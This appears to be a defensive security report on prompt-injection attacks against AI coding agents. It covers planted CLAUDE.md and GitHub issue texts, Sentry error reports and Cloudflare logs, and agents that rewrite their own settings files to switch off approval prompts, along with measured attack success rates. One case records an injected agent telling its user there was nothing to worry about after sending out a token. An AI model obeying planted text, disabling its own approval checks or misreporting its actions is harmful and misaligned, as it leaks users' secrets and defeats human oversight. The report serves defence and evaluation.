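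The other project was ambient-code, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads as project guidance, with instructions to alter the project's README and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the attacker's version. Claude refused to follow both these instructions and a second version rewritten to resemble normal review policy, and it posted a warning on each pull request.

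Sharma's own evidence shows that other defences in the campaign held besides the refusals, which Sharma calls the only one that did. The ambient-code workflow allowed Claude only four GitHub commands, for viewing and commenting, so Claude could not have changed the README even if the injection had worked. It could still have posted the false approval, since comments were allowed. Datadog's branch rules also held.

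In these two projects Claude refused all four planted requests, but in Khan's tests it complied every time. The models may have differed, but the wording surely mattered too. The hackerbot-claw texts openly mentioned overriding instructions and security tests, while Khan's looked like a routine technical step toward the real task. Because the hackerbot-claw attempts were clumsy, the four refusals are weak evidence of how Claude would respond to a careful attacker.

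### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The researchers planted text in pull request titles, issues and comments, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agents then exposed credentials through GitHub, so the attacker needed no server of their own. This was a demonstration, and SecurityWeek mentions no victims.

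Posting the text was enough for the attack to work on the Anthropic and Google products. Copilot starts work only when somebody at the project assigns it an issue, so the attack on it required a human decision. But the researchers put their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the person assigning the issue would have seen a harmless request.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid a reward, but they did rather little about them:

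- Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100, blocked one command and added security advice to its documentation. Its reply, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), was that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".
- Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the model's prompt.
- GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied more evidence it paid $500 and described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

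According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Projects on older versions therefore had no official notice, and anyone who measures the problem by counting CVEs will miss these three vulnerabilities.

Guan told SecurityWeek that the fixes do not solve the main problem, because the agents still have broad tools and run in the same environment as secrets. He believed the attack on Anthropic's product would still work with different wording, though he had not tried a full bypass after the fix. Anthropic's reply makes clear that if the product does not resist injection, the project that installs it has to limit the consequences.

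Isbarov and colleagues later got similar results when they ran eleven attacks against real workflows in throwaway repositories. They tested products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each company's product. The worst attacks used the method that hackerbot-claw had tried at ambient-code, in which a stranger's pull request includes a configuration file that the agent mistakes for the project's own instructions.

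Whether an attack worked often depended on small details of the server. One attack succeeded because a standard set-up step had left a login token in a file that the agent could read, while the sandbox and network limits stopped simpler attempts. Three simulators of agent attacks, which imitate the tools instead of running them, missed at least 10 of the 14 methods that worked on real servers. The researchers had to loosen one setting in Google's workflow before a stranger's pull request could reach any secrets. GitHub withholds secrets from such requests by default, so a project that hasn't changed this default is safer than the results suggest.

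### Limits that stand in for a person

Nobody is there to refuse a command when an agent runs unattended, so the project has to decide beforehand who may start the job, which tools the agent gets and which secrets it can access.

Anthropic's GitHub product normally checks that the person who triggers it has permission to change the repository. Cline and ambient-code had both turned this check off for all users, which Anthropic's documentation calls "a significant security risk". Many other products have no such check. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 1,033 ready-made components identified as AI-assisted through GitHub's marketplace or a keyword search, and found that only 21 let a project choose who may start them. However, 301 of the components used no language model and only 160 contained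 an agent that could act, so the figure is less alarming than it looks.

Wang and colleagues then analysed 13,392 workflows built on such components and confirmed that outsiders could exploit 496 of them, or just under 4%. They count any unwanted influence on what a workflow does, which includes both changing an issue's labels and running commands. Their example of the milder kind comes from OpenAI's Codex repository. They reported 187 of the flaws to maintainers and received responses to 26 of those reports.

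Limiting who can trigger an agent works better for code review than for issue sorting, because a sorting agent's job is to handle issues from strangers. It also doesn't help when a trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's text, as in the Copilot demonstration. In both cases, protection has to come from restricting the agent's tools and its access to secrets.

Hamsen and colleagues give an example of how narrow an agent's tools can be. Their agent, which labels pull requests, can read only one file, which contains the pull request's title, and edit only one other, where it writes a category. An ordinary script then checks that the category is one of three permitted words and applies the label. A stranger who takes complete control of the model can do no more than get the wrong label onto a pull request.

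The script's check matters because some workflows use the agent's output without validating it. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes act through a later step that uses this output, even if the agent has no dangerous tools. Listing the tools an agent may use is also safer than listing the ones it may not. Anthropic's response to Guan blocked a single command, but an agent with a general shell usually has several ways to get the same result.

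Tool limits are less precise than a maintainer's review. A maintainer can tell a helpful comment from an advertisement, while a list of permitted tools can only allow all comments or none. However, the list works the same way at any hour.

In the Datadog example, only the final script receives the token that can change labels, so the agent never holds it. The agent still needs a key for its own model, and Guan's team extracted such a key from Google's product. Cline had followed part of this advice by giving its issue job few permissions, but the cache still gave access to the publishing tokens. Khan therefore recommended that jobs with publishing secrets stop using caches. He also suggested publishing nightly versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that someone who stole the nightly job's token could not publish a release that ordinary users would install.

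## Demonstrations with malicious GitHub issues read through MCP servers

A project can limit an unattended agent to very little access, but a developer's own agent is harder to restrict because it often works through her GitHub account and can access whatever she can. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed how a stranger could exploit that access by filing an issue.

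### The Invariant Labs demonstration

The researchers set up a demo GitHub account with one public repository, for a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive information. They used GitHub's official MCP server to connect the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, running the then very new Claude 4 Opus. The MCP server acts with the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so a single login covered both the public and private repositories.

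The researchers, acting as the attacker, opened an issue on the game's repository. They praised the project but complained that its author was not well enough known. They asked for a new README section about him, based on all his repositories, and a list of everything else he was working on, and said he did not care about privacy. Willison considers the request for that list the key to the attack, because the server also had access to the private repositories.

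According to the AI Incident Database, the user asked Claude, "Have a look at issues in my open source repo pacman and address them!" Claude read the issues, followed the instructions in the planted one, read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Nobody had merged the text into the README, but anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so reviewing the change before merging it would not have prevented the leak.

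No real user lost anything, since the researchers owned the accounts and the data. They called their planted text "relatively simplistic", so the attack probably took little effort. They described one successful run and gave no success rate, so it's unclear how often the same text would work.

### The part played by "Always Allow"

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. They give no survey or usage figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the claim as something they "suspect". It is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't depend on it or test it. The researchers don't say which setting they used in their own run, so the run doesn't show that the attack gets past a person who confirms each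 call.

They don't say how many approvals were involved either. The agent had to read the issues, find the user's other repositories, open a file in at least one of them, write the new text to a branch and open the pull request, which takes at least five calls. It probably made more, because it drew on several private repositories and may have needed a separate call to create the branch.

Most of those approval prompts would have looked ordinary to a user who had just asked the agent to deal with her issues. A request to read a private repository would have looked odd because it had no obvious connection with Pac-Man. She would have had another chance to notice something wrong when the agent asked to write the new text, if the prompt displayed the text and she read it.

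"Always Allow" can remove one or both of these chances. GitHub's server uses the same tool to read a file from any repository, with the repository's name passed as a parameter. If the program saves "Always Allow" for the whole tool, a user who chooses it while the agent is reading her game's code also approves reading her private files. She could still catch the leak if she had kept confirmation on for the tools that write, but if she had allowed those too, nothing would have stopped the agent.

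DevClass points out that the MCP specification calls for a person to approve tool calls, but that checking every call becomes a burden when someone uses an agent heavily. Five or more approval prompts for one small request is already a lot.

### Why the researchers called it an architectural problem

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call their finding a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, which is rather misleading because they later explain that the server's code has no flaw. The server delivered a public issue, gave private files to their owner's agent and opened a pull request that the owner was entitled to open. Every call came with a valid login, and GitHub had no way to detect that the user had asked only about a game.

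They therefore attribute the problem to the combination of the agent, its tools and its permissions. Changing the model or the client would not remove it, and they conclude that GitHub "alone cannot resolve this vulnerability through server-side patches". Invariant sells software that controls agents from outside, so this conclusion serves its commercial interest. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion goes slightly too far, because GitHub can choose not to deliver strangers' text to an agent, and it later added an option to withhold that text.

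heise online also blames the MCP standard, which it criticises for putting session identifiers in web addresses and for weak rules on authentication. Those may be real weaknesses, but the researchers didn't need either of them.

### Would a token for one repository have prevented it?

An access token limited to the Pac-Man game's repository would have prevented this leak. Developers can connect to GitHub's MCP server with a personal access token, and GitHub lets them restrict that token to chosen repositories. Claude could still have followed the planted instructions, but it would have had no private data to publish.

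But developers move between projects. Someone who works on ten repositories must either keep swapping tokens or create one that covers all ten, which brings the problem back. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. They suggest a rule, enforced outside the model, that lets an agent use any repository but only one per session. This would have stopped the leak without a special token, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as changing a library and then the program that uses it.

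A narrow token also doesn't protect the repository it covers. An attacker could use the same kind of issue to ask for a subtle back door in the game. The token limits only what the agent can reach on GitHub, and a coding agent can usually also read files on the developer's computer.

### From a GitHub issue to a developer's disk

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which Michael Stepankin wrote in August 2025, describes an attack that used those local files. Stepankin was testing Copilot's agent in Visual Studio Code with issues he had planted the same week as Invariant's post. When he asked Copilot what one of these issues contained, it fetched the issue through GitHub's MCP server.

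With confirmation turned on in this test, Visual Studio Code required approval before running any tool from an MCP server. Its built-in tool for reading files never required approval, and its tool for fetching web pages didn't require it for sites on a trusted list. A flaw in how the program checked addresses against that list let Stepankin make his own site pass as trusted. GPT-4o read a GitHub token from a file on the disk, sent it to his site and told the user there was nothing to worry about.

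The only call the user could have refused was the one to open the issue, which she had asked for. Limiting the MCP server to one repository would not have helped, because the attack read the token from her disk and sent it out through another tool. Stepankin later repeated the theft through the editor's built-in browser, again without an approval prompt.

His account of the models is more mixed than Invariant's. They often ignored planted instructions at first, and he had to use tricks like those people use to get around a model's safety training. He found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant but could still fool it "reliably", though he gives no rates. This was again a researcher's demonstration. The VS Code team has since made both web tools ask before opening a new address.

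### Error reports that steered coding agents

A year later, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) applied the idea to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Tenet called the attack "agentjacking". A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

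Tenet's researchers formatted part of their error report to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error, and included a command that ran a package they controlled. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent read the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in controlled tests, with an 85% success rate. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, attributes the same figure to Claude Code alone. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could have used to send them false reports. A false report would have had no effect unless the organisation had also connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands.

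Invariant had used only its own accounts. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet's test package ran at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. Pinggy, a software company, describes the organisations as consenting. Tenet refers to "controlled testing" but also to how easily attackers can hijack agents "in the wild". If some of the organisations had not agreed, Tenet ran code on their computers without permission, which would be closer to a real attack even if the package was harmless.

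It is also unclear how many of these agents had confirmation turned on. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says the agents needed no further authorisation, which implies auto-approval or an allow rule. Pinggy, a second-hand source, reports that most of the failed 15% were agents that asked before running an unfamiliar package. If that is right, Tenet counted an approval prompt as a failed attack. The 85% would then mostly be agents that didn't ask, and the tests would not show how many developers would have approved the command. Some surely would have, because it looked like a diagnostic step for the error they wanted fixed.

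Tenet also tried instructing the agents to treat anything from a tool as untrusted, but they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that an agent mistakes the fake fix for the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data. This is his interpretation. Tenet has released free settings for Cursor and Claude Code which, according to Callahan, repeat the instruction to distrust such data and require a person to approve commands that come from external tools. Because the instruction failed in Tenet's own tests, the approval requirement probably provides most of the protection.

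Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's test. The problem is harder for Sentry than for GitHub, which knows who wrote an issue and whether that person can change the repository. Sentry accepts error reports from anonymous visitors by design, and genuine reports may well contain code.

At the DEF CON security conference in August, Tenet presented a follow-up that used false data in Sentry and two other services, Cloudflare and Datadog. Cloudflare's firewall logs blocked requests word for word, so an attacker can put text in the log by sending a request that the firewall will block. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads that text and may redirect the company's web traffic and email to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits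 AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code on the set-up Cloudflare recommends. The article doesn't give the approval setting, but Tenet's recommendations include having a person approve each command before the agent runs it.

The magazine also states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures are the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A company can use either service without connecting an agent to it.

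### What GitHub and the client makers have changed

GitHub (2025) first made its server check outgoing calls for exposed passwords and keys. In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter for hidden text, a way to load individual tools, and lockdown mode, which withholds text written by people who cannot change the repository. The two changes that are on by default would not have affected Invariant's attack:

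| Change to GitHub's MCP server | Default | Effect on Invariant's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks passwords and keys on their way into public repositories | On | None, since a salary and project names are not keys |
| Removes hidden text from issues and pull requests | On | None, since the planted text was visible |
| Lets the user load only chosen tools | All standard tools load | Stops the pull request if the user leaves out the writing tools |
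| Lockdown mode | Off | Hides the planted issue from the agent |

Lockdown mode would also have hidden the issues filed by all other strangers, even though the user had asked the agent to deal with issues. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter "crude" for this reason. GitHub says a project with other controls can safely turn lockdown mode off for some uses, including sorting new issues, which is the job Cline had given its agent.

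Lockdown mode also works poorly for people who read other projects' repositories. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes an August 2026 test on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server blocked an outsider's issue, as intended, but it also blocked one by somebody who probably had write access, because the tester's token could not look up the issue writer's permissions.

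Aikido (2026) lists faulty permission checks in lockdown mode, fixed in version 1.0.3, that could let a malicious user's text through. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes another lockdown mode flaw in versions up to 1.1.1. When several people shared one server, the server used the first user's login to check permissions for all of them.

Client makers have made it easier to skip approval for MCP tools. Stepankin wrote in 2025 that Visual Studio Code always asked before running one. According to current VS Code guidance, even the editor's manual setting "doesn't prompt for every action", because saved approvals and rules can let calls through. Cursor required approval for each MCP call by default in October 2025, and by May 2026 it let users approve chosen tools in advance. In Claude Code's default mode, a classifier would normally judge calls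 like the ones in Invariant's demonstration before any person saw them.

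## Advisories on agents that changed their own approval settings

In Stepankin's tests, an injected agent stole a token using tools that didn't require approval. Other researchers who examined Visual Studio Code in 2025 found that an injected agent could also turn off the remaining approval requirements. Coding agents keep their approval settings in files, some of which are in the project folder. An agent that can edit project files without approval may therefore be able to change those settings.

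Suppose the maintainer of the recipe website has confirmation turned on when she tells her agent to fix the teaspoon bug. This time the stranger's text includes a request for a small change to a settings file, placed before the request for the comment about tea. The agent changes the file without asking her to confirm, because the file is inside the project. The editor then reloads its settings and automatically approves every later call, including the one that sends the comment, which she would have refused.

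Vendors let agents edit freely because a user can normally review and undo the changes. Visual Studio Code showed each edit with buttons to keep or undo it. But as GitHub explains, the agent had already saved the file by then, so "keep" did nothing, and any program watching the file had already picked up the new contents. That rarely matters for ordinary code, which does nothing until somebody runs it, but the editor acts on its settings files as soon as they change.

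### GitHub Copilot, August 2025

The best-known flaw of this kind is CVE-2025-53773. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace the Red, reported that Copilot's agent could overwrite a project's settings file and turn on auto-approval for every tool. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported something similar. Stepankin had meanwhile used the same weakness to plant an issue that made the agent change how the editor launched an MCP server. The calculator opened before he could review the edit.

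Microsoft published its official advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), on 12 August along with a fix. It rated the flaw "Important", scored it 7.8 out of 10 and credited Rehberger, Vervier and a third finder, Ari Marzuk. "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location. The attacker's code runs on the victim's computer, and only after the victim takes an action in the program that triggers it.

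The official entries give little information about the fault. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the record in the public CVE catalogue, classes it as command injection, an old category that covers many kinds of software, and mentions neither settings nor approval. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a separate program from Visual Studio Code, where Stepankin found the fault. A company that checked its software against the catalogue would have updated Visual Studio and had no reason to look at Visual Studio Code.

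Microsoft and MITRE both give the vulnerability a score of 7.8, as does INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Social media posts often give 9.6, including many of those that Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) collects, but that score is wrong, or at least unofficial.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. Microsoft marked it as not exploited and judged exploitation "less likely", and it kept both assessments when it last revised the advisory on 8 September. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but its assessment is dated 13 August, one day after publication. The absence of reports is at most weak evidence that no attack occurred, because an attack would have changed only one line in a settings file on a developer's own machine, where Microsoft was unlikely to see it.

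Persistent Security, one of the finders, called the flaw "wormable", while CISA judged that attackers could not automate it. No worm has turned up since.

### How Microsoft closed the gap

Microsoft's advisory lists the repaired version of Visual Studio but doesn't describe what changed. By the time Stepankin's article appeared in late August, the agent in Visual Studio Code could no longer edit files outside the project. That stopped his attack, which had changed the user's personal settings, but not Rehberger's, which targeted a file inside the project. GitHub was still trying out a confirmation step for such files in the test version of the editor.

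The step reached everyone on 11 September, 30 days after the advisory. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now had to ask before editing common system folders, files outside the project and dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot, including many settings files). Users could add other files to the list. GitHub (2025) announced the change the next day as "an additional layer of safety". Microsoft may have blocked Rehberger's particular edit sooner, but it did not announce that in these notes.

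The same release changed the setting that approves every tool everywhere. Microsoft had noticed that people were turning it on without thinking much about the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. Microsoft renamed the setting and deliberately did not carry over users' old choices, so any entry an injected agent had left under the old name would also have stopped working. The editor also began showing what the release notes call a "deservedly scary-looking warning" the first time the setting takes effect, which would give users a chance to notice if an agent had switched it on.

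Marzuk wrote on 27 November that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had repaired the flaw again as CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives that flaw a score of 8.0 and, like the first, lists it as not exploited. This second entry does name Visual Studio Code, but it describes the problem only as "improper access control" and doesn't mention the earlier flaw. Marzuk's account is therefore the basis for connecting the two, and it is credible because Microsoft had credited him for the first flaw.

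### Cursor's unprotected new files

Cursor's agent could write to project files without approval, but it had to ask before editing a dotfile. In versions before 1.3.9, it did not have to ask before creating one, so a prompt-injected agent could add a settings file to any project that did not already have one.

Two advisories of 5 August 2025 cover this gap. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-54135, concerns the file that lists the MCP servers Cursor starts. An injected agent could create this file to make Cursor run a program of the attacker's choice. According to SecurityWeek, the company Aim Labs found this flaw. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-54130, concerns the editor's own settings file, which Rehberger had used against Copilot. Version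 1.3.9 fixed both flaws, presumably by making the agent ask before it creates such files as well. CISA had recorded no exploitation of either when it checked, within hours of publication.

The first flaw scored 8.6 and the second 7.5, and the whole difference comes from one judgement about whether the damage can spread beyond Cursor. Comparing either score with Microsoft's 7.8 is even less useful. The attacks work in much the same way, but Microsoft assumed that the attack was easy and needed the user to do something, whereas the Cursor scores are based on the assumption that it was hard and needed nothing from the user.

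Cursor then had to keep extending the protection. GCVE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* records Cursor's disclosure on 3 October 2025 that an injected agent could also abuse the settings file that describes a whole workspace. Cursor's terminal program had a separate flaw: it protected its own settings file, but the protection failed on some computers. NVD's *CVE-2025-61593 Detail* notes that Cursor had written a fix for this flaw but had not yet released it on 3 October.

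A 2026 flaw in Cursor could let an agent bypass the sandbox. Before version 3.0, Cursor checked whether a file the agent wanted to write was inside the project, but if the check could not reach an answer, Cursor wrote the file anyway. Rapid7, a security company, explains that an agent could use this to replace the program that runs the sandbox, and later commands would then run outside it. The user would have seen no approval prompt. When such a check cannot reach an answer, it should refuse the write or at least ask the user.

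### Amazon Q and Kiro

Commands can have the same weakness as file edits. A vendor lets the agent run a group of commands without asking because it considers them harmless, and then somebody finds a harmful use for one of them. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin of 7 October, answers a series of posts by Rehberger about these two products. Kiro is AWS's code editor with a built-in agent.

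| What ran without confirmation | Possible result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q: commands that search for files, search text or print text | Running the attacker's code | Confirmation required from 17 July 2025 |
| Amazon Q: commands that test a connection or look up an internet address | Leaking data inside the lookup | Confirmation required from 29 July 2025 |
| Kiro: edits to its own settings and MCP files | Running the attacker's code | Confirmation required from 1 August 2025, in Supervised mode only |

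The file-search commands in the first row are riskier than they sound because some can also start other programs. AWS adds that invisible characters could disguise what a command contained. The fix came out on the same day as the tampered version of the Amazon Q extension. The bulletin for the second row is unclear, because AWS writes both that the developer had to accept a suggestion containing the command and that the lookup went out without confirmation.

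Kiro's flaw is the closest to Copilot's. It affected both Autopilot mode, in which the agent works without waiting for the user, and Supervised mode, in which the user reviews its work. AWS added the confirmation step only to Supervised mode. Going by AWS's description, a prompt-injected agent in Autopilot could still rewrite Kiro's settings after the update. That is consistent with the user's choice of mode, but changed settings can outlast the session, so a developer who used Autopilot for one afternoon might find later sessions affected.

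AWS published the bulletin almost 12 weeks after the first repair, and it lists no CVE numbers for any of the three problems.

### Project settings that Amazon Q loaded without asking

In the Copilot, Cursor and Kiro cases, an injected agent had to write the dangerous setting. CVE-2026-12957, which Wiz found in Amazon Q, was simpler to exploit. An attacker could put the setting in a project and wait for somebody to open it, and the extension would run any commands in the project's configuration. This was not a prompt injection, because no model had to follow planted text, but it came from the same mistake of letting a project's files control what may run on the developer's machine.

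AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the attack works only if the user agrees to trust the workspace when the editor shows the prompt, but SecurityWeek describes the extension as acting "without first asking the user for permission". Both descriptions are fair, because the user had agreed to trust a folder but had never seen the commands. Approval dialogs that misdescribe what the user is agreeing to are a separate weakness.

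Wiz reported the flaw to AWS on 20 April 2026, and AWS released a fix on 12 May and the bulletin on 23 June. Amazon Q now asks for explicit approval before it starts any MCP server, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS*. It also gives those servers fewer of the developer's environment variables. The same audit found that the extension could write files outside the project by following a link inside the project, much as Cursor had, and AWS fixed that too.

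Protecting settings files from the agent would not have helped here, since the agent never changed them. A program also has to be careful about which settings it accepts from a project.

### Users who had kept confirmation on

A developer who left Copilot or Cursor on its standard settings, without choosing auto-approval, and read every approval prompt carefully could still have lost control of the machine. These flaws are therefore gaps in the confirmation process and should not be counted among the risks of switching it off.

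These flaws also make it harder to measure how much risk users add by turning off approval prompts. Unpatched versions did not ask before one kind of edit, so an attacker who knew about the flaw could do nearly as much to a careful user as to one who had turned every prompt off. Anyone comparing the two users in July 2025 might have wrongly concluded that confirmation was almost worthless. The comparison became fairer once the vendors had fixed the flaws.

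The advisories give some idea of what an attacker gains when an agent no longer needs approval. While Copilot still had to ask, an injected prompt could make it read files and change the project's code, and a user might catch the changes in review. Once Copilot had turned off the approval requirement, it could run any command the developer could run. CISA rates the technical impact of CVE-2025-53773 and both Cursor flaws of August 2025 as "total", its highest level.

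Stepankin's attack and the Cursor flaw involving MCP servers started the attacker's program directly through a settings file, without changing the approval settings, so a single unapproved edit was enough. Rehberger's attack shows more clearly what confirmation had been preventing, because his agent could not run commands until the approval prompts were gone.

### Protections in late 2026

The most direct fix is to require approval for edits to settings files. Cursor does this, as do Copilot in Visual Studio Code in its standard mode and Kiro in Supervised mode. Claude Code's exception for configuration paths has the same purpose. However, someone has to list the files to protect and may miss some. Cursor's advisories from August and October 2025 each concern a file, or a way of writing one, that its existing protection did not cover.

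A more robust approach is to keep approval settings out of the project. When Copilot runs on the user's own machine, it now takes approvals for terminal commands and web addresses from the user's personal settings, not the project's. An agent that rewrote the project's file, as in Rehberger's attack, should therefore gain no approvals of either kind, although the older type of session that Microsoft is retiring in February 2027 can still store some approvals with the project. Claude Code similarly ignores project settings that turn on bypass mode.

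Vendors can also define a safe area, as Codex does with the project folder, and require approval for everything outside it. Visual Studio Code requires approval before a terminal command writes outside the project, if it detects the write, but Microsoft warns that this detection is limited. Vendors also disagree about which commands are safe to run without approval. AWS began requiring approval for file searches after Rehberger's reports. In current Copilot sessions, a command classified as read-only can run without approval even if the user has written a rule requiring it.

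All of these protections depend on the mode. Copilot's "Allow all" level runs every tool call, including file edits, without confirmation. When a developer uses Visual Studio Code's agent management window to start a session in a separate working copy of the project, the session always runs at that level. The optional sandbox helps there but does not cover every tool.

Companies can ban bypass mode centrally instead of relying on the settings on each machine. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that forbids the mode in Copilot's terminal program and in Visual Studio Code from version 1.122. GitHub keeps the rule in one of the company's private repositories and applies it to everyone with a Copilot Business or Enterprise licence through that company. An injected agent on a developer's laptop can't lift the ban by editing a local file, though anyone who can change that repository presumably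 could. Administrators can also require manual approval for particular tools or make the sandbox mandatory. Visual Studio Code's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* describes an older method, which uses the systems that companies already have for managing Windows and Mac computers.

Visual Studio Code disables its Claude and Codex sessions when a company's managed Copilot settings apply, so a developer can't avoid a ban on bypass mode by switching to another agent inside the editor. GitHub's announcement covers only the two Copilot programs, so the company would need a separate rule for Claude Code opened in an ordinary terminal. The ban also leaves narrower allow rules available. It would have blocked Rehberger's attack, but Stepankin's would still have worked because it didn't need bypass mode.

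## How often injected agents act when nobody is asked

A company's decision on whether to ban bypass mode should depend partly on how often a model follows planted instructions when it can act without approval. To measure this, researchers plant instructions in a project, give the agent an ordinary task, let it run commands automatically and count how often it does what the attacker wanted. Since 2025 they have published attack success rates from zero to above 95%. Some of that range comes from differences between models, and probably at least as much comes from differences between attacks.

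### AIShellJack in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) describes an early large test called AIShellJack. The researchers wrote 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods real attackers use. These ranged from listing a computer's settings to creating user accounts and searching for saved passwords. The researchers put each instruction in a coding rule file, which tells an agent how to write code for a particular language or framework. Many developers download such files from strangers. A script then opened a real project containing the file and asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules.

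Commands ran automatically in both products. The researchers set Cursor to run every command without asking, and they turned on auto-approval for Copilot in Visual Studio Code with an empty list of forbidden commands. They gave the agent three minutes per test and ran each test once. These are the success rates on a TypeScript project:

| Model | Cursor | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Cursor ("Auto") | 83.4% | Not available |
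| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% | 41.1% |

The paper gives two figures for Gemini in Cursor. The lower one is probably right, because it and the other outcomes listed for that test add up to about 100%. With Cursor's "Auto" setting, attacks succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time across five projects, so the widely quoted "up to 84%" is the worst result in the study.

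Liu and colleagues counted an attack as a success when the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command didn't achieve it. In a sample of successes they checked by hand, the agent had fully carried out the intended action 89.6% of the time, so the rates for completed attacks would be about a tenth lower than the reported success rates.

The study has no comparison with approval turned on, so it doesn't measure how many attacks a user would have stopped. But an attack can avoid an approval prompt for terminal commands by having the agent write the harmful command into the project's own code. In another 314 tests, the planted text told the agent to do this, and in 277 of them the code contained the attacker's material. A developer who later ran the program could have run the command too.

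The range of 41% to 84% describes mid-2025 products and is a poor guide to current ones. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5, Google has moved on to Gemini 3, and Cursor's "Auto" setting can now choose different models. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the range but does not test newer models.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation in July 2026

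Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much lower figures. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts per model and setting. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or the loss of a password to a fake login page.

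| Agent and model | Bypass mode | Approval classifier on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Codex calls its bypass mode Full Access and its classifier mode Auto-review. The percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 and 42 successful attempts. If the Claude average covers the three models in the table, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

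The Claude models resisted almost all the attacks without Anthropic's classifier, so these tests provide very little evidence of how much it adds. The results for Sol are more informative about reviewers in general. With Auto-review on, about 70% fewer attacks on Sol succeeded, but 42 still did.

A result of 0 out of 720 also leaves room for a small risk. The attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. A common rule of thumb sets the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at three divided by the number of independent tests. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a limit of about 4%. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be below about 0.4%.

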